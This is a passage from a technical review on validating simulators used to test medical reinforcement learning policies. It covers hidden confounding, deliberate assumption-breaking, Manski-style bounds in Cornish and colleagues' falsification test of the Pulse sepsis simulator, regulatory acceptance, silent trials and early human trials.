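In the sepsis data, clinicians chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses at up to 18 four-hour steps. On test data, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two steps. When Spear and colleagues considered only the five fluid doses, it did so for the first four. One reason is that very few patients share the same treatment sequence, because there are 625 possible sequences after two decisions and 15,625 after three.

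Spear and colleagues showed that two common ways of reducing the variance, capping extreme weights and rescaling them, produced misleading improvements at later steps. Late in a course of treatment, for example, almost every weight reaches the cap, so the weighted comparison is nearly the same as an unweighted one.

The researchers could not tell whether the poor balance came from missing information, a poor model of clinicians' choices or too much noise in the check itself. Developers who use these records to build both a policy and its simulator therefore cannot take reassurance from the check, although the result does not prove that sepsis policies are confounded.

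Passing the check, which Spear and colleagues call a test for hidden confounding, would not rule out such confounding either. Suppose the records in the drug example also contained age, and age was unrelated to severity or treatment. The treated and untreated patients would have the same average age, so the check would pass, even though 90% of the treated patients and only 10% of the untreated ones were severely ill.

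Rhee's stroke study shows that confounding can also enter through the reward. Unlike in the drug example, the records included severity, but the reward still partly reflected severity.

Before adjusting the reward for patients' initial condition, Rhee calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result. The E-value was 18.37, which would normally suggest that hidden confounding was unlikely to explain the result. But an E-value does not measure whether a recorded factor has distorted the reward.

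Rhee then adjusted the two parts of the reward separately. Adjusting only the final disability score turned the policy's original advantage of 0.0101 into a disadvantage of 0.0065. Also adjusting the penalty for early deterioration left only a small advantage of 0.0025. For disability after one year, an advantage of 0.0133 likewise became a disadvantage of 0.0004.

Rhee estimates that the adjustment could also have removed up to 27% of a true treatment effect, but allowing for this raises the advantage only to about 0.0045, less than 3% of the smallest difference considered clinically important. The E-value is approximate because Rhee calculated it with a non-standard conversion. A simulator that scored policies with the unadjusted reward could repeat the original mistake, even if it predicted disability accurately.

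### Using a second simulator

Testers can run the policy in a second simulator with a different structure to check whether the results hold. When Curth and van der Schaar altered a benchmark's formulas, the results supported almost the opposite conclusions about the methods.

The second simulator needs different sources of information as well as a different structure. In the drug example, a neural network fitted to the same records would give the same mortality as a table, 36.5% with the drug and 14% without. A simulator based on laboratory studies of how the drug works might instead predict a benefit. The disagreement would give the developers a reason to investigate before going further, although it would not show which simulator was right.

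If two simulators give similar results, testers should list the assumptions the simulators share. Two sets of insulin equations from different research groups may both leave out exercise, for example, so a policy that passes in both could still fail when a patient goes for a run.

### Breaking assumptions on purpose

Testers can also write down the simulator's assumptions and break each one deliberately.

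| Assumption | Deliberate change | Policy that might then fail |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin sensitivity stays the same all day | Vary it by the hour | One that relies on a single fixed sensitivity |
| Sensor error is unrelated to sensitivity | Give more sensitive patients larger errors | One that is safe only if the two rarely occur together |
| Patients do not exercise | Add periods when muscles take up glucose faster | One that gives a full mealtime dose before exercise |
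| Surgery has no complications | Add complications at published rates | One that recommends surgery too readily |
| The records contain every reason for treatment | Add a hidden factor that affects treatment and outcome | One that withholds a useful drug |

Changing the simulator's assumptions one at a time shows which of them the policy depends on. Testers should then change several together. Panagopoulos notes that Poinsot and colleagues defended synthetic experiments in 2025 because they let researchers vary assumptions one at a time. They argued that researchers should also state their design choices openly and stress-test them.

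This method works only for assumptions that someone has thought to list. Clinicians and engineers who did not develop the policy may notice others. Some changes to the simulator also require outside information. A tester who added surgical complications to Synthea, for example, would need real data to know how often they occur and which patients are at risk.

### Adding a hidden factor of varying strength

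Unmeasured confounding is harder to vary realistically because nobody recorded the confounding factor. But a tester can add an invented factor to the simulator and find out how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

In the drug example, suppose that half of patients have a hidden condition that multiplies their risk of death by $k$, with or without the drug. Clinicians treat a share $q$ of these patients and a share $1-q$ of the others. For each $k$ and $q$, the tester sets the risks so that the simulator still reproduces the recorded mortality of 36.5% and 14%. Mortality if everyone or no one received the drug is then

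$$M_{\text{treated}}=0.365\,\frac{(k+1)/2}{qk+1-q},\qquad M_{\text{untreated}}=0.14\,\frac{(k+1)/2}{(1-q)k+q}$$

The table shows the results for a condition that multiplies the risk by five.

| Share of patients with the condition who are treated | Mortality if all are treated | Mortality if none are treated |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no confounding) | 36.5% | 14.0% |
| 60% | 32.2% | 16.2% |
| 70% | 28.8% | 19.1% |
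| 80% | 26.1% | 23.3% |
| 90% | 23.8% | 30.0% |

Withholding the drug looks better when clinicians treat fewer than about 83% of patients with the condition, and worse when they treat more. The last row is close to the truth but not exact, because severity in the example multiplies mortality by eight among treated patients and by five among untreated ones.

All five rows fit the records equally well, so more records of the same kind could not show which one is right. But the tester can now ask clinicians whether an unrecorded condition could raise mortality fivefold, and whether they would treat more than 83% of the patients who had it. If the condition multiplied mortality by less than about 2.6, the conclusion would still hold even if clinicians treated everyone who had it and no one else.

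The result depends on how the tester designs the hidden factor. A condition that changes during treatment, or that affects some patients' response to the drug, could give a different result. The next section covers methods that bound a policy's value without requiring the tester to choose a specific hidden factor.

### Using randomised data

Randomised data address the problem because chance decides who receives the drug, so severe patients are equally likely to be in either group, even if nobody records severity. A simulator fitted to the results would give about 22.5% mortality with the drug and 30% without, and a policy that withheld the drug would fail the test.

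A randomised trial with about 540 patients in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, so it would be more useful here than a million ordinary records.

Such trials are not always possible. Clinicians who believe a drug saves lives may refuse to withhold it from severely ill patients. If the trial enrolled only mild cases, a simulator fitted to its data would still be unreliable for severe ones. Zhao points out that the rapid randomisation used to test interventions such as mobile health messages could be unethical for a high-risk treatment.

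Randomisation also supports only the comparisons made in the trial. A trial that compares one dose with none does not show what happens at three times that dose. With 25 possible treatments at each of three decisions, a trial would need 15,625 groups of patients to cover every sequence. For most policies, randomised data can therefore correct only some of the simulator's responses, and the rest still depend on assumptions.

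### What a failure in a simplified simulator can show

A simplified simulator can still reveal a real failure in a policy if it represents the cause of that failure well enough. Showing that the policy is safe is much harder, because the simulator needs to include every important cause of harm.

The toy diabetes simulator models the body with a single equation, but it shows that a policy that assumes a sensitivity of 40 can give too much insulin to a patient whose sensitivity is 60. A more realistic simulator might show a larger or smaller drop in glucose, but the policy's mistake would remain.

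A simulated failure can also be false. In the confounded simulator, a policy that gives everyone the drug has a mortality of 36.5% and fails any comparison with current care. In reality, it would reduce mortality from 25.25% to 22.5%. Developers who trusted the simulated result would reject the better policy, so they need to find out why the policy failed and ask clinicians whether the same could happen in a real patient. Here, the policy would fail because the drug appeared to raise mortality, and a clinician who knew that the sickest patients usually received it could question that.

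Developers can also use simplified simulators to check the testing process itself. In the drug example, a developer could simulate the severe and mild patients, generate records in which clinicians treat mostly severe cases, and then delete severity from the records. They could train a policy and fit a second simulator on those records, then run all the planned tests. If the policy passed, the developer could run it in the original simulator, where withholding the drug results in 30% mortality. This would show that the tests can miss hidden confounding, before anyone relied on them for a real policy.

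## Checking the simulator against real patients

Finding out which of a simulator's assumptions are wrong requires data from real patients, because breaking the assumptions on purpose can only show which ones a policy depends on. Hospital records are the largest and cheapest source of such data. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) work out what records can establish about a simulator and apply the result to a widely used model of human physiology. They use "digital twin" to mean any simulator that predicts how a real process responds to interventions.

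### What a correct simulator would do

Consider all patients with the same starting measurements $x_0$, and a fixed sequence of treatments $a_{1:T}$, meaning one treatment at each step from 1 to $T$. If all these patients received that sequence, their conditions would develop in various ways, some more common than others. Cornish and colleagues call a simulator correct if its simulated courses vary in the same way and with the same frequencies:

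$$\text{distribution of }\hat X_{1:T}(x_0,a_{1:T})\;=\;\text{distribution of }X_{1:T}(a_{1:T})\text{ given }X_0=x_0$$

Here $\hat X$ is the course the simulator produces and $X$ is the course a real patient would have. Their distributions must match for every starting condition and every treatment sequence.

The simulator should reproduce how often an outcome occurs among similar patients, but it does not have to predict which of them will have it. If 10% of these patients would have a glucose below 54 mg/dL, then 10% of the simulated courses should too. This is enough for safety testing because a correct simulator also gives the right frequencies when a policy chooses each dose from earlier measurements. The policy's failure rate in the simulator would therefore match its failure rate in real patients, apart from chance.

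### Why records cannot prove a simulator correct

A patient's record shows only what happened under the treatment they received, but the definition also covers what would have happened under other treatments.

Suppose 80% of a group of patients received a certain insulin dose, and their glucose then averaged 120 mg/dL. The other 20% received a different dose. With the first dose, their glucose might have averaged 80 or 180, and the records would be identical either way. More records would make the 80% and the 120 more precise, but would give no information about how the other 20% would have responded to the first dose.

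Cornish and colleagues prove that even an infinite number of records cannot determine how all patients would have responded to a treatment sequence that some of them did not receive. So no test that uses records alone can certify a simulator. They note that this result is standard in causal inference but seems less well known among people who work on digital twins.

The simulator can in principle be certified if there is no unmeasured confounding, because patients who received a given dose can then stand in for patients with the same recorded history who did not receive it. Ordinary hospital records rarely meet this condition.

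A direct comparison with confounded records can even make the worse simulator look better. Cornish and colleagues give the example of a fleet of cars. Hard braking stops a car with new brake pads but makes one with old pads skid, so drivers with old pads avoid it. The data therefore show hard braking only in cars with new pads, and they do not include the age of the pads. A simulator that leaves out old pads will match these data, and a better simulator that includes them will look less accurate. Similarly, in the drug example from the previous section, a simulator with the true mortality of 22.5% would look wrong beside the recorded 36.5%.

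### Limits on the true result

Cornish and colleagues therefore try to prove a simulator wrong rather than right. They derive statements that must be true of any correct simulator, then use the patient records to look for one that is false of the simulator being tested.

The method extends a result that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. For patients who received the treatment, the tester uses the actual results. For everyone else, the tester assumes the lowest possible result to get a lower limit on the true average, and the highest possible result to get an upper limit:

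$$Q_{\text{lo}}=p\,m+(1-p)\,y_{\text{lo}},\qquad Q_{\text{up}}=p\,m+(1-p)\,y_{\text{up}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of patients who received the treatment, $m$ is their average result, and $y_{\text{lo}}$ and $y_{\text{up}}$ are the lowest and highest possible results.

Suppose glucose in the insulin example always lies between 80 and 180 mg/dL. Ignoring sampling error for now, the limits are

$$0.8(120)+0.2(80)=112,\qquad 0.8(120)+0.2(180)=132$$

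If everyone had received the dose, their average glucose would have been between 112 and 132. A simulator that gives an average of 140 is therefore wrong, whatever the clinicians' reasons for giving the other patients a different dose. A simulator that gives 125 is consistent with the records but could still be 12 too high, because the true average could be 113.

The distance between the limits depends on how many patients received the treatment. In the following table, the treated patients' average is always 120 and the possible range is always 80 to 180.

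| Share who received the treatment | Limits on the true average | Simulator giving 125 | Simulator giving 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 118 to 123 | Refuted | Refuted |
| 80% | 112 to 132 | Not refuted | Refuted |
| 40% | 96 to 156 | Not refuted | Not refuted |
| 10% | 84 to 174 | Not refuted | Not refuted |

Testers can apply the same calculation to a safety condition by scoring each course 1 if it breaks the condition and 0 if it does not. Suppose 80% of patients received the dose and 1% of those had a glucose below 54. The true rate of low glucose if every patient received the dose is between 0.8% and 20.8%. The upper limit is too high to be much use, but the lower limit can expose a simulator that makes treatment look too safe, such as one that produces low glucose in only 0.2% of courses.

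### Groups that depend on the response to treatment

Testers may want to check the simulator on a narrower group, such as patients whose blood pressure is still low after an hour of fluids. Manski's limits do not cover this case, because nobody knows which of the patients who received no fluids would still have had low blood pressure after an hour of them.

Cornish and colleagues solve this by following each patient only for as long as their treatment matches the sequence of interest:

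$$N=\max\{s\le t:\ A_{1:s}=a_{1:s}\},\qquad Q_{\text{lo}}=\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{\text{lo}}\mid X_{0:N}\in B_{0:N}\big]$$

$A$ is the treatment sequence the patient received, $a$ is the sequence of interest and $N$ is the last step at which the two still match. $B$ is the set of conditions that define the group, and the tester applies them only up to step $N$. $Y_{\text{lo}}$ is the patient's actual result if the whole sequence matches and the lowest possible result otherwise. The upper limit uses the highest possible result instead of the lowest.

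Suppose the sequence of interest is fluids in both of the first two hours, and the tester has records for 1,000 patients.

1. In the first hour, 200 patients receive no fluids. They stay in the calculation with unknown results.
2. Of the 800 who do receive fluids, 500 recover and 300 still have low blood pressure. The tester removes the 500 who recovered.
3. In the second hour, 270 of the remaining 300 receive fluids again.

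The tester therefore knows the result for 270 of the 500 patients, or 54%, so the gap between the limits is 46% of the possible range. Some of the 200 patients in the first step would have recovered with fluids and do not belong in the group. Keeping them adds unknown results, which can only widen the limits.

If the tester had used all 1,000 patients, and clinicians had given more fluids to only 50 of the 500 who recovered, the result would be known for 320 patients. The gap between the limits would be 68% of the range. Narrower groups can give tighter limits because clinicians tend to treat similar patients in similar ways. Cornish and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on their limits without further assumptions.

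### Allowing for chance

The limits and the simulator's average are both estimates from a finite number of courses. For each of them, Cornish and colleagues calculate a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any quantity with a fixed range:

$$\Delta=(y_{\text{up}}-y_{\text{lo}})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of courses and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of wrongly rejecting a correct simulator. They reject a simulator as too high only if its average minus its margin is above the upper limit plus that limit's margin.

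In the insulin example, the upper limit is 132 and the simulator's average is 140. With 500 real and 500 simulated courses and $\alpha$ at 5%, each margin is about 6.1. The simulator's average could then be as low as 133.9 and the upper limit as high as 138.1, so the tester cannot reject the simulator. With 2,000 courses of each kind, the margins shrink to about 3.0. The lowest plausible average is then 137.0, which is above the highest plausible upper limit of 135.0, so the tester can reject the simulator.

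### The Pulse sepsis study

Cornish and colleagues used this method on the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source whole-body simulator popular in medical education and research. Earlier assessments had compared Pulse's output with values from the medical literature and expert opinion. Cornish and colleagues compared it with hourly measurements from 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, taken during their first four hours in intensive care. Each hour's treatment was one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

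The study used 583 of the patients to decide what to test and the other 11,094 for the tests. It grouped patients by sex, age band and whether the measurement of interest was above or below its median. This gave 721 combinations of measurement, treatment sequence and group. For each combination, it tested two hypotheses, that Pulse's average was too low and that it was too high, for a total of 1,442.

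They then simulated 26,115 courses in Pulse, starting each from a real patient's measurements and applying the treatment sequence under test. Because they were testing so many hypotheses, some correct ones would be rejected by chance, so they used a stricter threshold that kept the risk of any false rejection at 5%.

They rejected 85 hypotheses, covering nine of the 14 quantities they tested. (Their text says ten quantities, but their tables show nine.)

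| Quantity | Hypotheses | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride in the blood | 94 | 24 |
| Sodium in the blood | 94 | 21 |
| Potassium in the blood | 94 | 13 |
| Skin temperature | 86 | 10 |
| Calcium in the blood | 88 | 5 |
| Glucose in the blood | 96 | 5 |
| Carbon dioxide in arterial blood | 70 | 3 |
| Bicarbonate in the blood | 90 | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 154 | 2 |

Pulse's errors for any given quantity were all in the same direction. For example, its values were too low for chloride and skin temperature, and too high for sodium and glucose. If simulated glucose starts or stays too high, testing an insulin policy on sepsis patients in Pulse may miss cases in which the policy would cause dangerously low glucose.

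The rejections do not show what caused an error. The version of Pulse in the study accepts starting values for only seven features: age, sex, weight, heart rate, breathing rate and two measures of blood pressure. It uses defaults for everything else, including sodium, chloride and glucose. Some rejections may therefore reflect wrong starting values, and the simulated response to treatment may be more accurate than the table suggests. The simulated patients also received the middle dose of each dose category and had food and water in the third hour, which may not match what happened to the real patients.

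The test rejected none of the 92 hypotheses about mean arterial pressure, the usual target of a vasopressor policy. This is weak reassurance, since Hoeffding's inequality makes the test cautious about rejecting hypotheses. When Cornish and colleagues used bootstrapping, which estimates the margins by repeatedly resampling the data, they rejected 281 hypotheses, including three about mean arterial pressure. Bootstrapping is more sensitive, but its error rate is only approximate.

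When Cornish and colleagues did not define groups by the response to treatment, they rejected only 22 of 690 hypotheses (3%), compared with 6% in the main analysis.

How the measurements were prepared also restricts what the study can show about safety. Values below the 20th percentile of the patients used to set up that test were replaced with the 20th percentile, and values above the 80th with the 80th. This keeps the possible range narrow and the limits tight. But if the 20th percentile for glucose is 100 mg/dL, readings of 40 and 95 both count as 100. The tests can therefore find an error in typical values but would barely detect dangerous extremes. A tester concerned about low glucose should score it as an event, as in the example above.

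### Why a close match was misleading

The usual way to check a simulator is to plot its output beside patient records, but this can favor results that a formal test rejects. Cornish and colleagues plotted bicarbonate levels from the Pulse simulator beside those of real patients who had received the same treatments, for two treatment sequences. Pulse's average was closer to the patients' average for the first sequence than for the second. However, the test rejected Pulse's output in the first hour of the first sequence and did not reject it at any point in the second.

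The test depends on the share of patients who received the treatment as well as the size of the difference. In the earlier table, a simulator that gives 125 differs from the treated patients' average by only 5. If 95% of patients received the treatment, the other 5% could not have raised the true average above 123, so the simulator must be wrong. A simulator that gives 150 differs by 30, but if only 40% of patients received the treatment, the other 60% could account for the whole difference.

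Cornish and colleagues found the same with glucose. In two groups of patients, the charts of simulated and real readings looked almost identical, but the team rejected Pulse's result in only one group.

### Errors the test cannot find

A simulator that exactly reproduces the average of the treated patients will always pass, because that average lies between the two limits. The confounded simulator in the drug example therefore passes. Half of those patients received the drug and 36.5% of them died, so true mortality with the drug is between 18.25% and 68.25%. Of the other half, 14% died, so true mortality without the drug is between 7% and 57%. The simulator's figures of 36.5% and 14% are within these limits, and so are the true figures of 22.5% and 30%. Confounding never makes the test wrongly reject a simulator, but here the test also fails to detect the error that would lead a policy to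 withhold a useful drug.

The test therefore suits simulators built from physiological equations, such as Pulse, better than those fitted to the same records. A fitted simulator could still fail in groups or treatment sequences that its designers did not fit closely.

The test also has little power for rare treatments. In the sepsis data, patients received no vasopressor in 86% of the 46,708 recorded hours, and the highest vasopressor dose without fluids in only 145 hours. If 1% of a group received a treatment and their glucose averaged 120, the average if everyone had received it could be anywhere from 80.4 to 179.4, almost the whole possible range. The records are therefore least useful for checking the simulator at the doses where a new policy differs most from clinicians.

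Testers can narrow the limits by adding assumptions. Suppose clinicians are confident that the 20% of patients who did not receive the insulin dose would have averaged between 100 and 150 if they had. The limits then narrow from 112–132 to 116–126, and a simulator that gives 130 fails. That conclusion is only as reliable as the clinicians' judgement, so testers should report both sets of limits.

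Finally, the method assumes that future patients will respond like those in the records. The MIMIC-III data come from one hospital between 2001 and 2012. If patients or their care have changed since then, a simulator that agrees with the records could be wrong today, and one that the records refute might now be more accurate.

### Standards and regulatory acceptance

Judging a simulator takes more than statistical tests. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for computational models of medical devices. According to Cornish and colleagues, it gives a risk-based framework for assessing a model's credibility from many factors, including the quality of its source code and the form of its equations. They see a significant gap between such guidelines and a procedure that developers could apply directly, and they offer their test to help fill it.

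In a risk-based assessment, the evidence required for a model depends on what people will use it for. A simulator used to choose between two learning algorithms can be fairly crude, because a wrong choice wastes some time. If developers use the same simulator to set the first doses given to patients, an error could injure someone, so they need much stronger evidence that its simulated patients respond realistically to those doses.

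The UVA/Padova diabetes simulator has the best-known regulatory acceptance, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Papers often describe it as "FDA-approved" or as "FDA-accepted", the term used in *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Frost and colleagues explain that the simulator is an accepted substitute for animal studies before human trials, including for the software in an artificial pancreas. A good result in the simulator can therefore replace a good result in animals, but not a human trial. It also does not mean that the FDA has approved the policy under test, as "FDA-approved" might suggest.

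The acceptance also applies to a particular simulator of type 1 diabetes, and is not evidence of how well the equations describe someone with sepsis who needs insulin in intensive care. Many researchers use modified or rewritten versions. Frost and colleagues, for example, ran a faster version of a public program and changed the time between decisions. This was reasonable for an experiment on training data, but a developer relying on regulatory acceptance should check that it covers the exact version in use.

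### Silent running

In a silent trial, also called silent running, the policy receives live data from real patients, and the software stores the policy's recommendations without showing them to the clinicians treating those patients.

Checking the simulator against real patients can reveal practical problems that neither simulated patients nor tidy research datasets contain, such as a laboratory result that arrives two hours late or a disconnected sensor that sends zeros. The developers can also compare how often the policy recommends a dose above a safety limit for real patients and for simulated ones. If it exceeds the limit in 0.1% of simulated decisions but 2% of real ones, the real patients or their data differ from the simulated ones in a way that affects the policy's recommendations.

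Developers can also test the simulator by giving it a patient's measurements at each decision and the treatment the clinician chose, then storing its forecast before the next measurement arrives. Suppose the simulator gives a range that should contain the next glucose reading 90% of the time. If only 780 of 1,000 readings fall within their predicted ranges, the ranges are too narrow, and failure rates calculated from the simulator may be too low.

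Silent running cannot show what the policy's doses would have done, because patients receive the doses clinicians choose. A simulator that forecasts accurately in this test could still be wrong about the policy's doses. The limits described above also apply to these data.

During silent running, developers can collect information that older records lack. When the policy and the clinician disagree, a researcher can ask the clinician soon afterwards to explain their decision, without revealing the policy's recommendation. A clinician might have given less insulin because the patient was about to go to physiotherapy, or withheld a vasopressor because the family had chosen comfort care. A reason that keeps coming up but is missing from the data may be an unmeasured confounder, which developers can start recording and add to the simulator.

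### Trials in people

Few studies have taken a reinforcement learning policy all the way to human patients, and the results are hard to compare with simulations.

*Reinforcement Learning Versus Proportional-Integral-Derivative Control of Hypnosis in a Simulated Intraoperative Patient* (Moore, Quasny and Doufas, 2011) is an early example from anaesthesia. It describes a reinforcement learning controller for propofol, a drug that keeps patients unconscious. The controller aimed for a target on the bispectral index, a measure of the depth of anaesthesia calculated from brain activity. Moore and colleagues tested it on simulated surgical patients and compared it with a conventional controller.

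The group then tested the approach in healthy volunteers, and Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) report in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* that control was more accurate and stable than in other researchers' published anaesthesia studies. This shows that a controller developed in simulation can work in people, at least under close supervision. But the earlier studies may have involved different kinds of patients. Healthy volunteers are also easier to manage than surgical patients, who may need more anaesthetic when the surgeon makes an incision and less if they lose blood. Moore and colleagues call for more rigorous clinical studies.

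In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients to build a "patient model" that predicts glucose from a patient's history and insulin doses. The policy learned partly by interacting with this model, which served as its simulator, and partly by imitating clinicians' doses.

The patient model's predictions were off by an average of 38 mg/dL in patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data and 41 mg/dL in patients from elsewhere. Both averages are more than a third of the width of the target range, 70 to 180 mg/dL. The tests used the doses that clinicians had given, so they do not show whether the model correctly predicts the effect of a different dose.

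Wang and colleagues found that patients had better glucose control when their actual doses were close to the policy's recommendations. Good recommendations could explain this result, but so could differences between the patients. Those whose glucose is hard to control may need unusual doses, and they would tend to do worse whether or not the policy's recommendation was right.

Wang and colleagues next compared the policy's recommendations with those of 15 physicians for 40 patients, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. The policy differed from the panel by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior physicians, 1.27 for intermediate physicians and 0.95 for senior physicians. This comparison did not simulate how the patients would respond, although Wang and colleagues call it a simulation study. It measures agreement with experts, which is a useful check for unreasonable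 doses but does not predict the effect on glucose.

Finally, Wang and colleagues tested the policy in a trial of 16 patients. Average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL, and no patient had severe low glucose. The fall is encouraging, but the trial had no control group, so some of it might have happened without the policy. Glucose often improves when people with poorly controlled diabetes enter hospital and receive regular meals and close attention. The absence of severe lows is also limited evidence, because with no events in 16 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 17%. The researchers describe the results as preliminary.

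The other two human trials in Frost and colleagues' review were also early tests. In 2023, Gao and colleagues tested a controller for deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes in the brain to relieve symptoms of Parkinson's disease. In February 2026, Fan and colleagues published a pilot study that mainly tested whether a digital treatment programme for incontinence after prostate surgery was feasible.

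No study on Frost and colleagues' list includes trials in both simulated and real patients, so none shows whether a policy's failure rate in simulated patients predicts its failure rate in real ones.

Developers could start to fill this gap by writing down the simulator's predictions before a trial begins. They would need to predict the average result and failure rate for each treatment group, then simulate patients like those who enrolled. Randomising the treatment would remove the main weakness of hospital records. In the insulin example, the records only narrowed the true average under the dose to between 112 and 132. If a large group randomised to that dose averaged 130, the simulator's prediction of 125 would be about 5 too low.

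A trial would have to be large enough to detect an error in the simulator's predictions. If glucose varies between patients with a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, the average of 16 patients has a standard error of 7.5 mg/dL, so a difference of 5 mg/dL between the predicted and observed averages could easily be chance. With 400 patients, the standard error is 1.5 mg/dL. Checking a predicted failure rate of 1% would also take hundreds of patients.
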